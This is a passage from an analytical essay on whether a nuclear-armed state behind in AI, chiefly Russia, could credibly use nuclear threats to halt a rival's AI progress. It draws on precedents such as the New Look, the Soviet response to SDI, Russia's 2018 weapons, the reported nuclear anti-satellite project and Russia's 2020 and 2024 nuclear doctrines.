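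Scholars often expect a nuclear state with weak conventional forces to threaten nuclear use early in a war. *Russian Nuclear Strategy and Conventional Inferiority* (2021), by the political scientist Kristin ven Bruusgaard, finds that Russia did rely more on nuclear weapons when its army was weakest, but that its strategists turned to conventional missiles as these became available. One attraction of such missiles is that threats to use them are more believable in a small war. If her account is right, Russia treated nuclear threats as a stopgap while it repaired its army. It has no comparable prospect of catching up in AI, so it might have to rely on nuclear threats indefinitely to make up for that gap.

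### Escalating to end a war

Western officials and scholars disagree about whether Moscow had a policy of "escalate to de-escalate", which would mean using a few nuclear weapons in a conventional war to shock the enemy into stopping. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review attributed such thinking to Russia and used it to justify new low-yield American weapons.

Some evidence supports this view. In 1999 three Russian officers published an article in *Voennaya Mysl*, the main Russian military journal, about using nuclear weapons to de-escalate a war. Russian forces rehearsed something similar in the Zapad-99 exercise. A 2003 Defence Ministry paper defined de-escalation as forcing an enemy to stop fighting by threatening or carrying out strikes with conventional or nuclear weapons. In its 2017 naval policy, Russia said that showing it was ready to use tactical nuclear weapons was an effective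 deterrent during an escalating conflict.

Sceptics answer that officers can discuss an idea without it becoming policy. Bruno Tertrais (2018), in *Russia's Nuclear Policy*, argues that the evidence is weak and that Russia's large exercises no longer included such limited nuclear strikes. The public doctrines had also become more restrictive by 2010. Ven Bruusgaard has also disputed the claim that Russia lowered its nuclear threshold. Russia kept a 2010 nuclear policy paper secret, so outsiders cannot settle the question from public documents.

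Most plausibly, Russian planners wanted the option of limited nuclear strikes in a large war that they were losing, but had not decided when they would use them. That is much less alarming than a plan to seize territory and then frighten NATO into accepting the loss. Even if the Pentagon was right, the policy applied to a war that had already begun.

### China's alternative

China drew a different lesson from the Kosovo war. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called an accident. The political scientist Fiona Cunningham told The Wire China that President Jiang Zemin then ordered the armed forces to strengthen China's defences. The armed forces looked for quick solutions and chose offensive cyber operations and anti-satellite weapons. China was already developing precision conventional missiles, after American support for Taiwan in the 1995–96 crisis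 convinced it that a war over the island would probably involve the United States.

Cunningham calls this approach strategic substitution. A state pairs a restrained nuclear policy with aggressive use of non-nuclear weapons that could cause a war to escalate. Cyberattacks can disrupt power or water supplies across a whole country. An attack in space would break an unspoken limit, which might suggest that China was willing to break others. These weapons also share technology with nuclear forces, so an attack on satellites might blind an adversary's nuclear early-warning system, and a missile in flight might be carrying a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The adversary must accept the damage or be the first to use nuclear weapons.

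In Cunningham's comparison, nuclear weapons have the "starring role" in Russia's deterrent, while in China's they support other weapons. China's approach does not require it to claim that it would start a nuclear war, which is the least believable part of a nuclear threat. But this approach still depends on guessing how much damage the enemy will tolerate. Cunningham says it might not work, and that China may underestimate how much the United States cares about its reputation when it defends Taiwan. The United States can also weaken the threat by dispersing its forces and backing up its expensive satellites with smaller, cheaper ones.

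For a state behind in AI, the nearest equivalent would be cyberattacks and conventional missiles, which could at least damage data centres. But China developed its weapons for a war over Taiwan, close to its own coast, whereas Russia would be using such weapons to stop AI work in Virginia or Texas.

### From stopping an invasion to stopping research

The financial reasoning behind the New Look also applies well to states behind in AI. Russia and North Korea have already paid for their nuclear weapons, while catching up in AI would cost far more than they can afford. This explains why they might make a nuclear threat, but not why a state leading in AI should believe it.

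NATO and Russia both threatened to use nuclear weapons in response to an invasion. An invasion is easy to recognise, whereas the dispute over MAIM's red lines showed how hard it is to say which advance in AI should trigger an attack. A defender also decides whether to carry out its threat after the enemy has started a war. In the credibility model, an invasion pushes q, the chance of domination, close to 1, and it creates a serious risk of nuclear war whether or not the defender uses nuclear weapons first. A state that attacked a rival's data centres would be starting the war itself, to prevent a danger that might never arise. NATO's Military Committee ruled out starting a war as contrary to the alliance's principles.

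These threats were also more credible because they defended territory. It was easy to believe that West Germans would fight for West Germany, and later that Russia would fight for Kaliningrad. In a dispute over AI, the research takes place on the leader's own soil. If Russia threatened data centres in Virginia, the United States would be defending its homeland, so its nuclear threat would be the more believable one. Russia might care just as much about the outcome, but it would have to prove this, and the United States would not.

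NATO's forces also stood in the path of a Soviet attack. By the end of 1954 the United States was sending nuclear-capable artillery and missiles to its troops in Europe. An invading Soviet army would have had to fight those troops, whose commanders would have wanted to use their nuclear weapons before losing them. An American company would not set off such a fight by starting an AI training run. Russian forces would attack only if someone in Moscow ordered it, and everyone would know that he could decide not to.

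A nuclear weapon could certainly destroy a data centre, which is large and cannot move. In that respect, a data centre is an easier target than an army. But NATO needed only to break up an attack that might succeed or fail within weeks, whereas a strike on data centres, like the sabotage proposed under MAIM, might only delay the rival's work.

The nuclear balance also favoured NATO in the 1950s more than it favours Russia or North Korea today. In MC 48, the Military Committee counted on American nuclear superiority to give the alliance a major advantage in the first weeks of a war. Russia today is only roughly equal to the United States in nuclear forces, and North Korea is far weaker. Russia after 1991 is a better comparison in this respect, because it had no nuclear superiority over NATO either, but it was trying to protect itself from attack rather than extract concessions from NATO.

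Both precedents look even weaker for threats meant to prevent something less than an invasion. Watson observes that American nuclear power did not deter communist forces in Indochina in 1954. Russia's arsenal did not stop NATO from bombing Yugoslavia, or from admitting Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999 and the three Baltic states, once part of the Soviet Union, in 2004. NATO's enlargement resembles an AI lead more closely than an invasion does, because it was gradual and peaceful, took place outside Russia, and made Russia relatively weaker. Moscow objected strongly but did not go to war with NATO over it. It did attack Georgia and Ukraine, which wanted to join, but it used conventional weapons, and neither country had a defence treaty with the United States.

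The precedents would apply much better if a rival used its AI to attack Russia or disable its nuclear forces. Russia's survival would be at stake, and its nuclear threats already cover such an attack. To stop the research beforehand, Russia would have to persuade the rival that Russia considered building the AI as intolerable as using it.

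## How Moscow answered American leads in missile defence and space

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme into ways of destroying Soviet missiles in flight. This programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), often called Star Wars, is a closer precedent for AI than the invasions that NATO and Russia feared, because the United States was doing research on its own soil, in fields where the Soviet Union was behind, and success could have deprived Moscow of its ability to retaliate. Russia has since faced similar problems with the missile defences that the United States began building after 2002 and with an American lead in satellites that Russian industry is very unlikely to match.

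### The Soviet Union and Star Wars

SDI would have needed computers that could track thousands of objects in space, tell warheads from decoys and aim weapons at them within minutes. Soviet officers knew how far behind they were in computing. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American arms for a generation or two. He said modern weapons depended on computers, which American children played with, while the Soviet Defence Ministry did not have one in every office.

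The Soviet government accused the United States of trying to take away its ability to retaliate. Even a leaky defence was reason to worry, because it could stop the few Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike, as in Pimpale's scheme. In August 1983 Moscow proposed a treaty to ban weapons in space and suspended its own anti-satellite tests. That autumn it walked out of arms talks over new American missiles in Europe, not over SDI.

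In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructs the Soviet response to SDI from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. Soviet officials thought they could either build something similar or find cheap ways to defeat SDI. The second approach became known as an asymmetric response.

Soviet scientists preferred to defeat Star Wars, the planned American missile defence system. A commission under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. In December 1985 Velikhov told reporters that the Soviet Union would not join in "adventures" like Star Wars and that its countermeasures would be twice as cost-effective, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*.

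In fact the Soviet government had approved a programme much like SDI five months earlier. It wanted the technology for a multilayered missile defence by 1995, in case it decided to build one. The programme grouped dozens of projects under two headings, D-20 for ground-based defences and SK-1000 for space weapons. The projects included orbiting lasers, space mines and anti-satellite missiles. Podvig finds that the defence industry used SDI as an opportunity. Most of the projects were older than SDI, and the industry even included the Mir space station, probably because that made the station's funding safer.

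The most advanced of the laser projects was Skif, a spacecraft meant to attack satellites. Engineers had no suitable laser, so they hurried to launch a mock-up with a low-power aiming laser and practice targets. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear missiles if the United States would limit its missile defence, but Reagan refused. Gorbachev still hoped for a deal, and a Soviet weapons test in orbit would have undermined his case, so officials cancelled the experiments. The mock-up was still launched on 15 May 1987. It had to turn halfway round before firing its engine to reach orbit, but it turned a full circle, fired in the wrong direction and burned up over the Pacific, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026). By September all work on Skif had stopped.

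Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on countermeasures, and they presented their plans in July 1987. Missiles would burn out sooner, leaving less time to hit them during launch, and spin so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. They would release better decoys and carry warheads that glided through the atmosphere. One design gave a heavy missile eight second stages, so that a defender would face eight targets much earlier in the flight. A companion programme would develop ways to attack SDI's satellites.

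Most of these measures used proven technology and were relatively inexpensive. Podvig argues that they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop worrying about SDI and resume cutting weapons. By the end of 1987 Moscow had dropped its demand for limits on SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. It never implemented the missile countermeasures. By 1990 only three of the anti-SDI projects had reached flight tests: a gliding warhead called Albatros and two ground-launched anti-satellite weapons. One of the anti-satellite weapons entered service in 1991, and Russia retired it two years later.

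Some Americans believe that SDI won the Cold War by forcing the Soviet Union into a race it could not afford. The CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (November 1987) called Moscow's choice a "resource dilemma". Podvig finds no sign that the Soviet response measurably increased the burden of military spending, since the expensive projects already existed and most of the others never got past the planning stage. One adviser's papers cannot settle what SDI cost Moscow, but they are much better evidence than the later recollections of Soviet officials, who contradicted each other. Soviet leaders did give SDI a great deal of attention. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* reports that Gorbachev spoke in 1986 of overcoming the "obsession" with it, and that the space scientist Roald Sagdeev thought his country had "overbought" the American programme.

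Podvig describes no Soviet threat to attack the laboratories working on SDI. Moscow came closest to coercion when it refused to cut its missiles unless the United States limited its defences. A nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI could try a similar bargain, offering nuclear cuts in return for restraint in AI. The Soviet offer at Reykjavik was extraordinarily generous, but it failed. The United States eventually scaled SDI back because of cost and technical difficulties rather than Soviet pressure. The Clinton administration ended the programme in 1993, so a Soviet strike in 1983 would have been a response to a danger that never materialised.

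The Soviet Union could answer SDI cheaply because SDI was designed only to stop missiles, and missiles could be modified to get past it, for example by adding decoys. No similar countermeasure would make up for a rival's faster AI research. A state behind in AI also has less reason to expect the technology to disappoint. Velikhov's commission was right that beam weapons were many years away, but AI has been advancing faster than many forecasters expected.

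### The weapons Putin announced in 2018

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences. The United States left it in 2002 and began to install interceptors, which it said were meant to stop missiles from countries such as North Korea. In March 2018 President Putin told the Russian parliament that he had warned Washington he would respond, and presented new nuclear weapons that he said could get past any defence.

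| Weapon | How it would get past missile defences | Record up to late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avangard, a gliding warhead | Manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere instead of falling on a predictable path | In service since December 2019 |
| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Has enough range to fly around radars and interceptors | Putin announced a successful test in October 2023; Russia launched another on 21 October 2025 |
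| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Travels underwater to coastal targets | Putin announced a test under nuclear power in October 2025 |
| Sarmat, a heavy missile | Can approach over the South Pole, while American radars mostly face north | One test failed in September 2024; Russia announced the second success on 12 May 2026 |

Some of these ideas were old. Avangard descends from the Albatros glider, which engineers flew twice in 1990 and Russia tested again in 2004 in response to a later American missile defence plan. Sarmat's southern route revives the approach of a 1960s Soviet weapon that would have entered orbit, flown the long way round the Earth and then dropped on its target. The Soviet Union developed that weapon to evade Safeguard, an early American missile defence. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the United States chose to overlook the weapon because it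 was too inaccurate to threaten the American deterrent and because Washington wanted to preserve the new treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit.

Burevestnik has had the worst history. In August 2019 an explosion during work at sea killed five Russian nuclear specialists, and American officials concluded that they had been recovering one of the missiles. The Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) reported that many Western experts were still sceptical when Putin announced the 2023 test. The 2025 launch from the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya went better. The Russian military said the missile flew for about 15 hours and covered 14,000 kilometres. *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (Brumfiel and Jin, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology think they have worked out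 how it flies, and quotes an analyst who called it "almost certainly a terrible idea" but not an impossible one. In August 2026 both aircraft that Russia uses to track missile tests flew to Novaya Zemlya. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) described this as a sign that Russia was preparing another launch.

Russia did not need any of these weapons to get past the American defences of 2018. At their estimated hit rate, the 44 American interceptors would stop about 24 warheads on average, and Russia has well over a thousand on long-range missiles. The new weapons are insurance against a far better defence that the United States might build later. They are expensive, but Russia can build them without having to guess when a rival's research has become intolerable.

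Moscow has also threatened force. In May 2012 General Nikolai Makarov, then chief of the General Staff, said Russia might strike American missile defence sites in Eastern Europe pre-emptively if the situation got worse. The following year the United States cancelled the most advanced interceptors it had planned for those sites. It cited a lack of money and moved resources to Alaska to defend against North Korea. The United States opened a site in Romania in 2016 and another in Poland in 2024, and Russia attacked neither.

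Makarov's warning was close to what a state behind in AI would attempt, because Russia was threatening to destroy a rival's technology before the rival could use it. The circumstances were also unusually favourable, with only two sites, both in known locations and within range of Russia's conventional missiles. But both were in NATO countries, so an attack would have risked war with the whole alliance over interceptors too few to endanger Russia's deterrent. Data centres in the United States would be much harder to threaten in this way.

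### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger missile defence, now called Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in orbit. His order cited rivals' new ways of delivering nuclear weapons as one reason. Putin's weapons had therefore given the United States another argument for building more defences, rather than persuading it to limit them.

Russian officials have complained about Golden Dome in much the same terms their predecessors used about SDI. In August 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, said that Golden Dome included offensive capabilities despite its defensive label, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. In October a Foreign Ministry official, Konstantin Vorontsov, told the agency that the United States planned to put weapons in space very soon.

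The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects Russia to react to Golden Dome as the Soviet Union did to SDI, by spending more on anti-satellite weapons and on unusual ways of delivering warheads. Russian military writers were already studying how to defeat interceptors in orbit before Trump announced the project. This response seems the most likely. Interceptors have to circle the Earth on predictable paths, and the countermeasures of 1987 would still make interception harder. But launches are much cheaper than in the 1980s, so the United States could put up far more interceptors than it could under Reagan, and Russia has less money than the Soviet Union had. If Pimpale is right that AI will also make interceptors much cheaper, Russia's offsets may stop working, which would give it a stronger motive to threaten the satellites themselves.

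### A nuclear weapon against satellites

In February 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon to destroy other satellites. That July, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said American intelligence had followed the project for almost a decade and thought Russia was "getting close", according to MeriTalk's *Top Intel Officials Russia Close to Having Nukes in Space*.

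Russia is weak in space. The Jamestown Foundation's *Rumors Spread of Russia’s Prospective Use of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* puts Russia's output at 15 to 17 satellites a year, which depend on imported electronics. More than 13,000 satellites now operate in low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 kilometres, and most belong to Starlink, the American internet network that Ukraine's army relies on. Shooting down a few would achieve little. Defense One's *How Russia, China envision nuking US satellites* (2024) explains that the Pentagon is building huge constellations so that they can withstand ordinary anti-satellite weapons.

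In articles from the military journal *Voennaya Mysl* that the Foreign Policy Research Institute reviewed, Russian writers describe Western commercial satellite networks as able to recover quickly from partial losses. They propose blinding satellites with lasers, releasing clouds of material that block signals to the ground, and launching jamming satellites into Starlink's orbits. None of these methods would reliably disable thousands of satellites at once.

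A nuclear explosion in space might disable many satellites at once. Its X-rays would immediately damage satellites within sight, and the Earth's magnetic field would trap electrons from the blast in a belt that other satellites would pass through repeatedly. Cole's *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* describes a November 2026 study by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Princeton that modelled a one-megaton explosion about 480 kilometres above the South Atlantic. The explosion disabled about 98% of the satellites in the model within a week. Experts cited in Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026) give a lower figure of a third of the satellites in low orbit within hours or days, with further damage from debris later. By either estimate, one bomb would undo much of the advantage of having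 so many satellites.

Russia would lose satellites too, but its forces depend on them less than Western forces do. Pentagon officials attribute the space nuclear weapon project to Russia's weakness in conventional arms, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Weaker Conventional Military Led Russia to ‘Asymmetric’ Space Nuke*. Similarly, a writer at the Federation of American Scientists says that Putin spent heavily on unorthodox nuclear projects in the 2000s, while his army was weak, and that this may be another of them. In both explanations, Russia is turning to nuclear weapons to make up for weak conventional forces.

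This threat is also easier to believe than a threat against a city. An explosion in orbit would probably kill few people directly and hit no country's territory, so a Russian leader might hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. In the credibility model's terms, the chance of success, s, is high and the chance of escalation, e, is perhaps lower than for any other use of a nuclear weapon. Acton (2024), in *Space Nukes Are Bad*, argues that the weapon is dangerous partly because Washington knows Moscow might actually use it.

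Escalation would still be a serious risk. Soviet and Russian planners have treated destroying American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war, the Foreign Policy Research Institute notes, so American commanders might assume that missiles were about to follow. The explosion would also ruin China's satellites in low orbit, and Russia gets most of its imported AI chips through China.

### What Russia has built, and what it denies

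The public evidence for the weapon is limited. In February 2022, Russia launched a satellite called Cosmos 2553 into an unusually high orbit, about 2,000 kilometres up. Russian officials said it was testing equipment under radiation. Mallory Stewart, an American arms control official, replied in 2024 that radiation there was too weak for the accelerated tests Russia described. Podvig told Cole in an interview that the United States links the satellite to the weapons project but has said it carries nothing nuclear. The satellite may have failed in late 2024.

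On 23 November 2026 three German news organizations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S. According to the reports, as summarized in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December* (Lewis, 2026), Russia has kept the finished satellite near Moscow for several years, and intelligence agencies warned in early November that it could go into orbit within 60 days, or by early January 2027. Lewis could not tell how confident the agencies were, because the German articles variously say that Russia "could" launch the satellite, intends to, or apparently plans to.

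Podvig told Cole that the evidence of anything nuclear was "extremely thin". He thinks Sputnik-S may be the delayed second satellite in the same series as Cosmos 2553, and he points out that keeping a bomb in orbit is not the best way to explode one there, since a missile could carry it up when needed. American officials are much more confident. In October 2026, the Defense Intelligence Agency published its assessment that Russia is developing the weapon. *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that thousands of satellites could suddenly fail. It seems reasonable to believe that Russia has worked on such a weapon, given how long American intelligence has followed it, but it is much less certain whether Russia has decided to put one in orbit.

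Russia denies the allegations. According to Cook's *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (2026), Putin said in February 2024 that he opposed nuclear weapons in space, and the Russian embassy in Berlin called the Sputnik-S reports "part of a propaganda campaign". In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the United Nations Security Council to reaffirm the 1967 treaty ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia said that the Council should ban all weapons in space, and proposed its own resolution the next month, which did not get enough votes. The veto was an odd choice if Russia wanted to reassure other countries, though it does not prove that Russia plans to break the treaty.

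Denying that the weapon exists also limits what Russia can gain from it. Russia cannot openly demand that the United States cut Starlink's service to Ukraine or abandon Golden Dome in return for keeping Sputnik-S on the ground. Rumours may make American planners more cautious in a war, but no one can tell from them what Russia wants the United States to stop doing.

The United States and its allies have not slowed down in space. American companies have kept launching satellites, and NATO answered the November reports by promising to protect "every inch" of its territory (Singsit, 2026, *Nato vows to protect territory after reports of Russian nuclear satellite*). Meduza reports that an official of Germany's cyber and information command suggested developing weapons that could disable hostile satellites, because protecting German satellites against a nuclear explosion would be enormously expensive.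 If Western countries build these weapons, Russia will have provoked them into developing a way to attack its own small satellite fleet.

Almost all AI computing is still done on the ground, where radiation from a nuclear explosion in orbit could not reach it, although the electromagnetic pulse could cause power cuts. If companies move data centres into space, Russia could disable them with such an explosion without attacking American soil. But it would also destroy the other satellites in the same orbits, including China's and its own.

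## Russia's nuclear doctrine of 2020 and 2024, and where AI fits

A Russian threat over AI would be easier to believe if Moscow had announced, well before any crisis, that a rival's AI might lead it to use nuclear weapons. Russia publishes the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. President Putin approved one version in June 2020 and a broader one on 19 November 2024. Neither mentions AI. Training a powerful model would not meet any of the conditions, but some of the things a rival might later do with AI would.

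The policy has several English names because translators disagree about the Russian word *osnovy*. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute (2024) explains why it prefers "Fundamentals" to "Basic Principles", the Russian Foreign Ministry's name for the 2020 version. The ministry has since adopted "Fundamentals" too, in its *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). CNA's *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020) is an American research organization's informal translation of the 2020 version, so small differences in wording between it and the ministry's 2024 text may come from the translators.

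### What Russia changed in 2024

Both versions of the doctrine list the military dangers that Russia wants its nuclear forces to deter and, separately, the conditions under which it might use them. The two lists are easy to confuse, but the list of dangers is much broader. In 2024, for example, Russia added large military exercises near its borders to the dangers, but it does not claim a right to respond to an exercise with nuclear weapons.

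In 2020 Russia named six dangers:

- forces near its borders that include means of delivering nuclear weapons
- missile defences, medium- and short-range missiles, precision and hypersonic weapons, armed drones, and directed-energy weapons such as lasers
- missile defences and strike weapons in space
- other states' nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction
- the uncontrolled spread of nuclear weapons and the technology to make them
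- nuclear weapons stationed in non-nuclear states

Russia kept all six dangers in 2024 and added anti-satellite weapons to the third. Besides the exercises, it added three others: alliances expanding towards its borders, attempts to cut off part of its territory (for instance, by blocking vital transport routes), and attacks on hazardous sites that could cause an environmental disaster.

The conditions for use also became broader.

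| | 2020 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional attack | On Russia, when "the very existence of the state is in jeopardy" | On Russia or Belarus, if it creates "a critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity |
| Ballistic missiles | Reliable information that missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies | The same |
| Weapons of mass destruction | An enemy uses them on the territory of Russia or its allies | Also covers Russian forces and facilities abroad |
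| Interference with retaliation | Enemy action against critical state or military sites that nuclear forces need in order to respond | Nearly the same |
| Massed air attack | Not mentioned | Reliable data that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons have taken off and are crossing the Russian border |

The first row has attracted the most attention, including in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. A country can face a critical threat to its territorial integrity without its existence being in danger. Russia also claims Crimea and four other Ukrainian regions, so by Russia's account Ukraine is already attacking Russian territory. The new threshold partly undoes the narrowing of 2010 and is closer to the vaguer wording of 2000. Russia has not said what makes a threat critical. The president would presumably decide, since he alone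 decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

The 2024 doctrine added a massive air attack to the conditions for possible nuclear use. The attack does not have to threaten Russia's sovereignty, and Russia did not say how many drones count as massive.

Three further changes are aimed at Ukraine's supporters. Russia now regards aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state takes part in or supports it, and aggression by one member of an alliance as aggression by the whole alliance. It also directs its deterrence at countries that provide territory or resources for an attack on Russia.

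Russia's 2024 doctrine leaves out some of the more reassuring language of the 2020 version. In CNA's translation, Russia in 2020 saw nuclear weapons "exclusively as a means of deterrence", promised to comply with its arms control obligations and aimed for a "minimally sufficient" arsenal. In 2024 it removed the promise and the words "exclusively" and "minimally". Russia still calls nuclear use an extreme measure that it would take only when forced to.

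Putin signed the 2024 version on the thousandth day of the full-scale war in Ukraine, shortly after President Biden had allowed Ukraine to fire longer-range American missiles into Russia. Asked whether the timing was deliberate, the Kremlin's spokesman said Russia had published the document "in a timely manner", according to ABC News' *Russian President Putin signs a new doctrine that lowers the threshold*. Moscow evidently uses revisions of the doctrine as warnings, and it could issue another over AI, because the document allows Russia to adjust the policy as circumstances change. No 2026 amendment seems to be public.

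### Training, disarming and hacking

Suppose an American company trains a model far stronger than any before it, and Russian intelligence concludes that the model will soon automate AI research. None of Russia's conditions for nuclear use would apply, because all of them require an enemy to have launched, used or damaged something. The model would not be on Russia's list of dangers to be deterred either. Since 2024, however, that list has covered the development of missile defences and anti-satellite weapons as well as their deployment, so it already includes some technologies that nobody has used yet. Adding military AI would therefore be a small step, but Russia would only be declaring that it wanted to deter the danger. It has made the same declaration about missile defences and has never attacked them.

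Russia could call a superintelligent AI a weapon of mass destruction, a term neither version of the doctrine defines. This would not help it much, because the doctrine treats another state's possession of such weapons as a danger and only their use as grounds for a nuclear response. Russia could also cite its principle that an adversary should be uncertain about the scale, time and place of a nuclear response, but that principle does not cover the reasons for one, which Russia publishes in a list. To threaten war over a training run, Russia would have to go beyond its own doctrine or rewrite it.

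The doctrine fits somewhat better if the rival uses AI to build weapons that could disarm Russia. Its list of dangers includes the interceptors, precision missiles and drones in Pimpale's scenario. It does not mention radar satellites or software that can spot a missile truck in a photograph. These are not weapons, but disarming Russia would depend heavily on them.

However, the conditions for nuclear use would apply only once the attack was under way. Russia reserves the right to fire when it detects incoming ballistic missiles or a massed air attack, so it could launch before most of its weapons were destroyed. It has not reserved the right to strike a rival merely for becoming able to disarm it. A rival could put its satellites into orbit a few at a time over several years without meeting any of these conditions.

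One condition in the doctrine leaves Moscow some room for interpretation, because enemy actions need only affect the infrastructure that Russian nuclear forces rely on to retaliate. Jamming Russia's early-warning satellites would fairly clearly meet this condition. Russia could argue that an underwater drone following one of its missile submarines without touching it also affected its ability to respond, but the argument would be strained.

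A cyberattack that disabled nuclear command would meet this condition in both versions. The doctrine does not mention cyberattacks by name, but it does not limit how the enemy might act, so hacking should count as much as bombing. Russia's threat to retaliate is also fairly believable, because in the credibility model a state about to lose its ability to retaliate would put q, the chance of domination, close to 1.

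The condition may be too easy to meet. An enemy does not have to disable anything, so Russia could claim that malware found in a command network was enough, even if foreign spies had put it there to read messages. Russian officers would have to work out who was responsible and what the intruders intended, perhaps within minutes and with some of their own communications down. If AI makes such intrusions cheaper and more common, officers will have more chances to misjudge one.

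But Russia would have the same grounds for a nuclear response if people carried out such an attack without AI, and it would have none if the rival kept its powerful models out of Russian networks. The doctrine could therefore discourage a country leading in AI from using the technology in some ways, but it would not stop that country from extending its lead.

### Putin, Medvedev and Stefanovich on AI

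In 2017, Putin made his remark about ruling the world to schoolchildren. He told them he did not want anyone to have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. RBC reported that when he revised his view on 26 November 2026, he added that superiority depended on people and autonomous systems working together.

In the same appearance, at an AI conference in Moscow, Putin treated the gap mostly as an industrial problem. The state broadcaster Vesti quoted him as saying that shortages of electricity, grid capacity and complex components were becoming the bottleneck of the technology race. He proposed updating Russia's national AI strategy to run to 2036. According to the state outlet RT, he said Russia would keep relying on "sovereign" foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models that it builds itself. A week earlier, he had claimed that Russia had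 major competitive advantages in energy for AI and was ready for international cooperation.

These plans are to build AI at home and find partners abroad. They may be unrealistic, since Russian businesses already use Chinese models for much of their work, but a leader preparing the public for a confrontation over American AI would probably talk differently. Putin came closest to a military concern when he warned that Russia's critical infrastructure needs protection from incidents involving AI. That relates to the hacking scenario, though the report includes no threat from him to retaliate.

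Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, has been more hostile. On 28 August 2026 he told a media festival that the biggest AI companies were mostly Western and carried out their governments' policies, willingly or not. He said they were hostile to Russia and supplied its enemy with information and targeting data, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. In October he made a milder complaint, that Western AI corporations were making it harder to keep users' personal data safe.

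The targeting complaint is the closest connection between current AI and the doctrine. If American companies help Ukraine choose targets in Russia, Moscow could say that a nuclear state is supporting a non-nuclear one in a joint attack. Medvedev did not make that claim in the remarks RIA Novosti reported. Even if he had, he would have been objecting to AI that an enemy was already using against Russian forces. The United States could meet that objection by restricting what it shares with Ukraine, without slowing its AI research.

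Russian strategists use the concept of strategic stability, which might seem to cover AI. Stefanovich (2026), a researcher at IMEMO, a state research institute in Moscow, writes in *Стабильная стратегичность* that people use the term in very different senses. He finds the narrow definition the most elegant. Under that definition, strategic stability means that no state has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Officials at the Russian Defence Ministry sometimes use a much broader definition that includes international terrorism and the struggle over information.

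The choice of definition determines which advances in AI count as upsetting stability. Under the narrow definition, a rival's AI does so only if it makes a first strike more attractive, for instance by exposing Russian missile launchers. Under the broad one, almost any foreign advance in AI could count, including a chatbot that Moscow regards as a source of propaganda. Russia could more easily complain about AI under the broad definition, but its complaints would be easier to dismiss, because few people would expect it to fight a nuclear war over propaganda.

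Stefanovich argues for legally binding limits on what each state may do, rather than more threats. He thinks lasting peace requires more than knowing which of the other side's red lines are real and not crossing them. He adds that the current administration in Washington seems to have no interest in discussing the newer versions of strategic stability that China has helped to develop. AI would be difficult to limit this way because it is so hard to measure.

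Russia has resisted some international rules on military AI. In late 2025, Russia and the United States both voted against a United Nations General Assembly resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. Under both the 2020 and 2024 versions of Russia's doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. This implies that a person makes the decision, although Russia has not promised that a person always will.

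None of Putin, Medvedev or Stefanovich threatened force over a rival's AI progress in these statements, and no such threat from any other senior Russian official seems to be on record. The absence of threats is weak evidence against Russian plans for covert sabotage, which a government would not announce in advance, but stronger evidence against plans for nuclear coercion, which can only work if the rival hears the threat. Its absence from Medvedev's statements is especially significant because he has often made nuclear threats over Ukraine.

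### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026, two years to the day after Putin signed the new doctrine, he met Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. It was the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They issued a short joint statement, which appears in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons.

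Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date for it and did not announce talks on cutting their arsenals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has long refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

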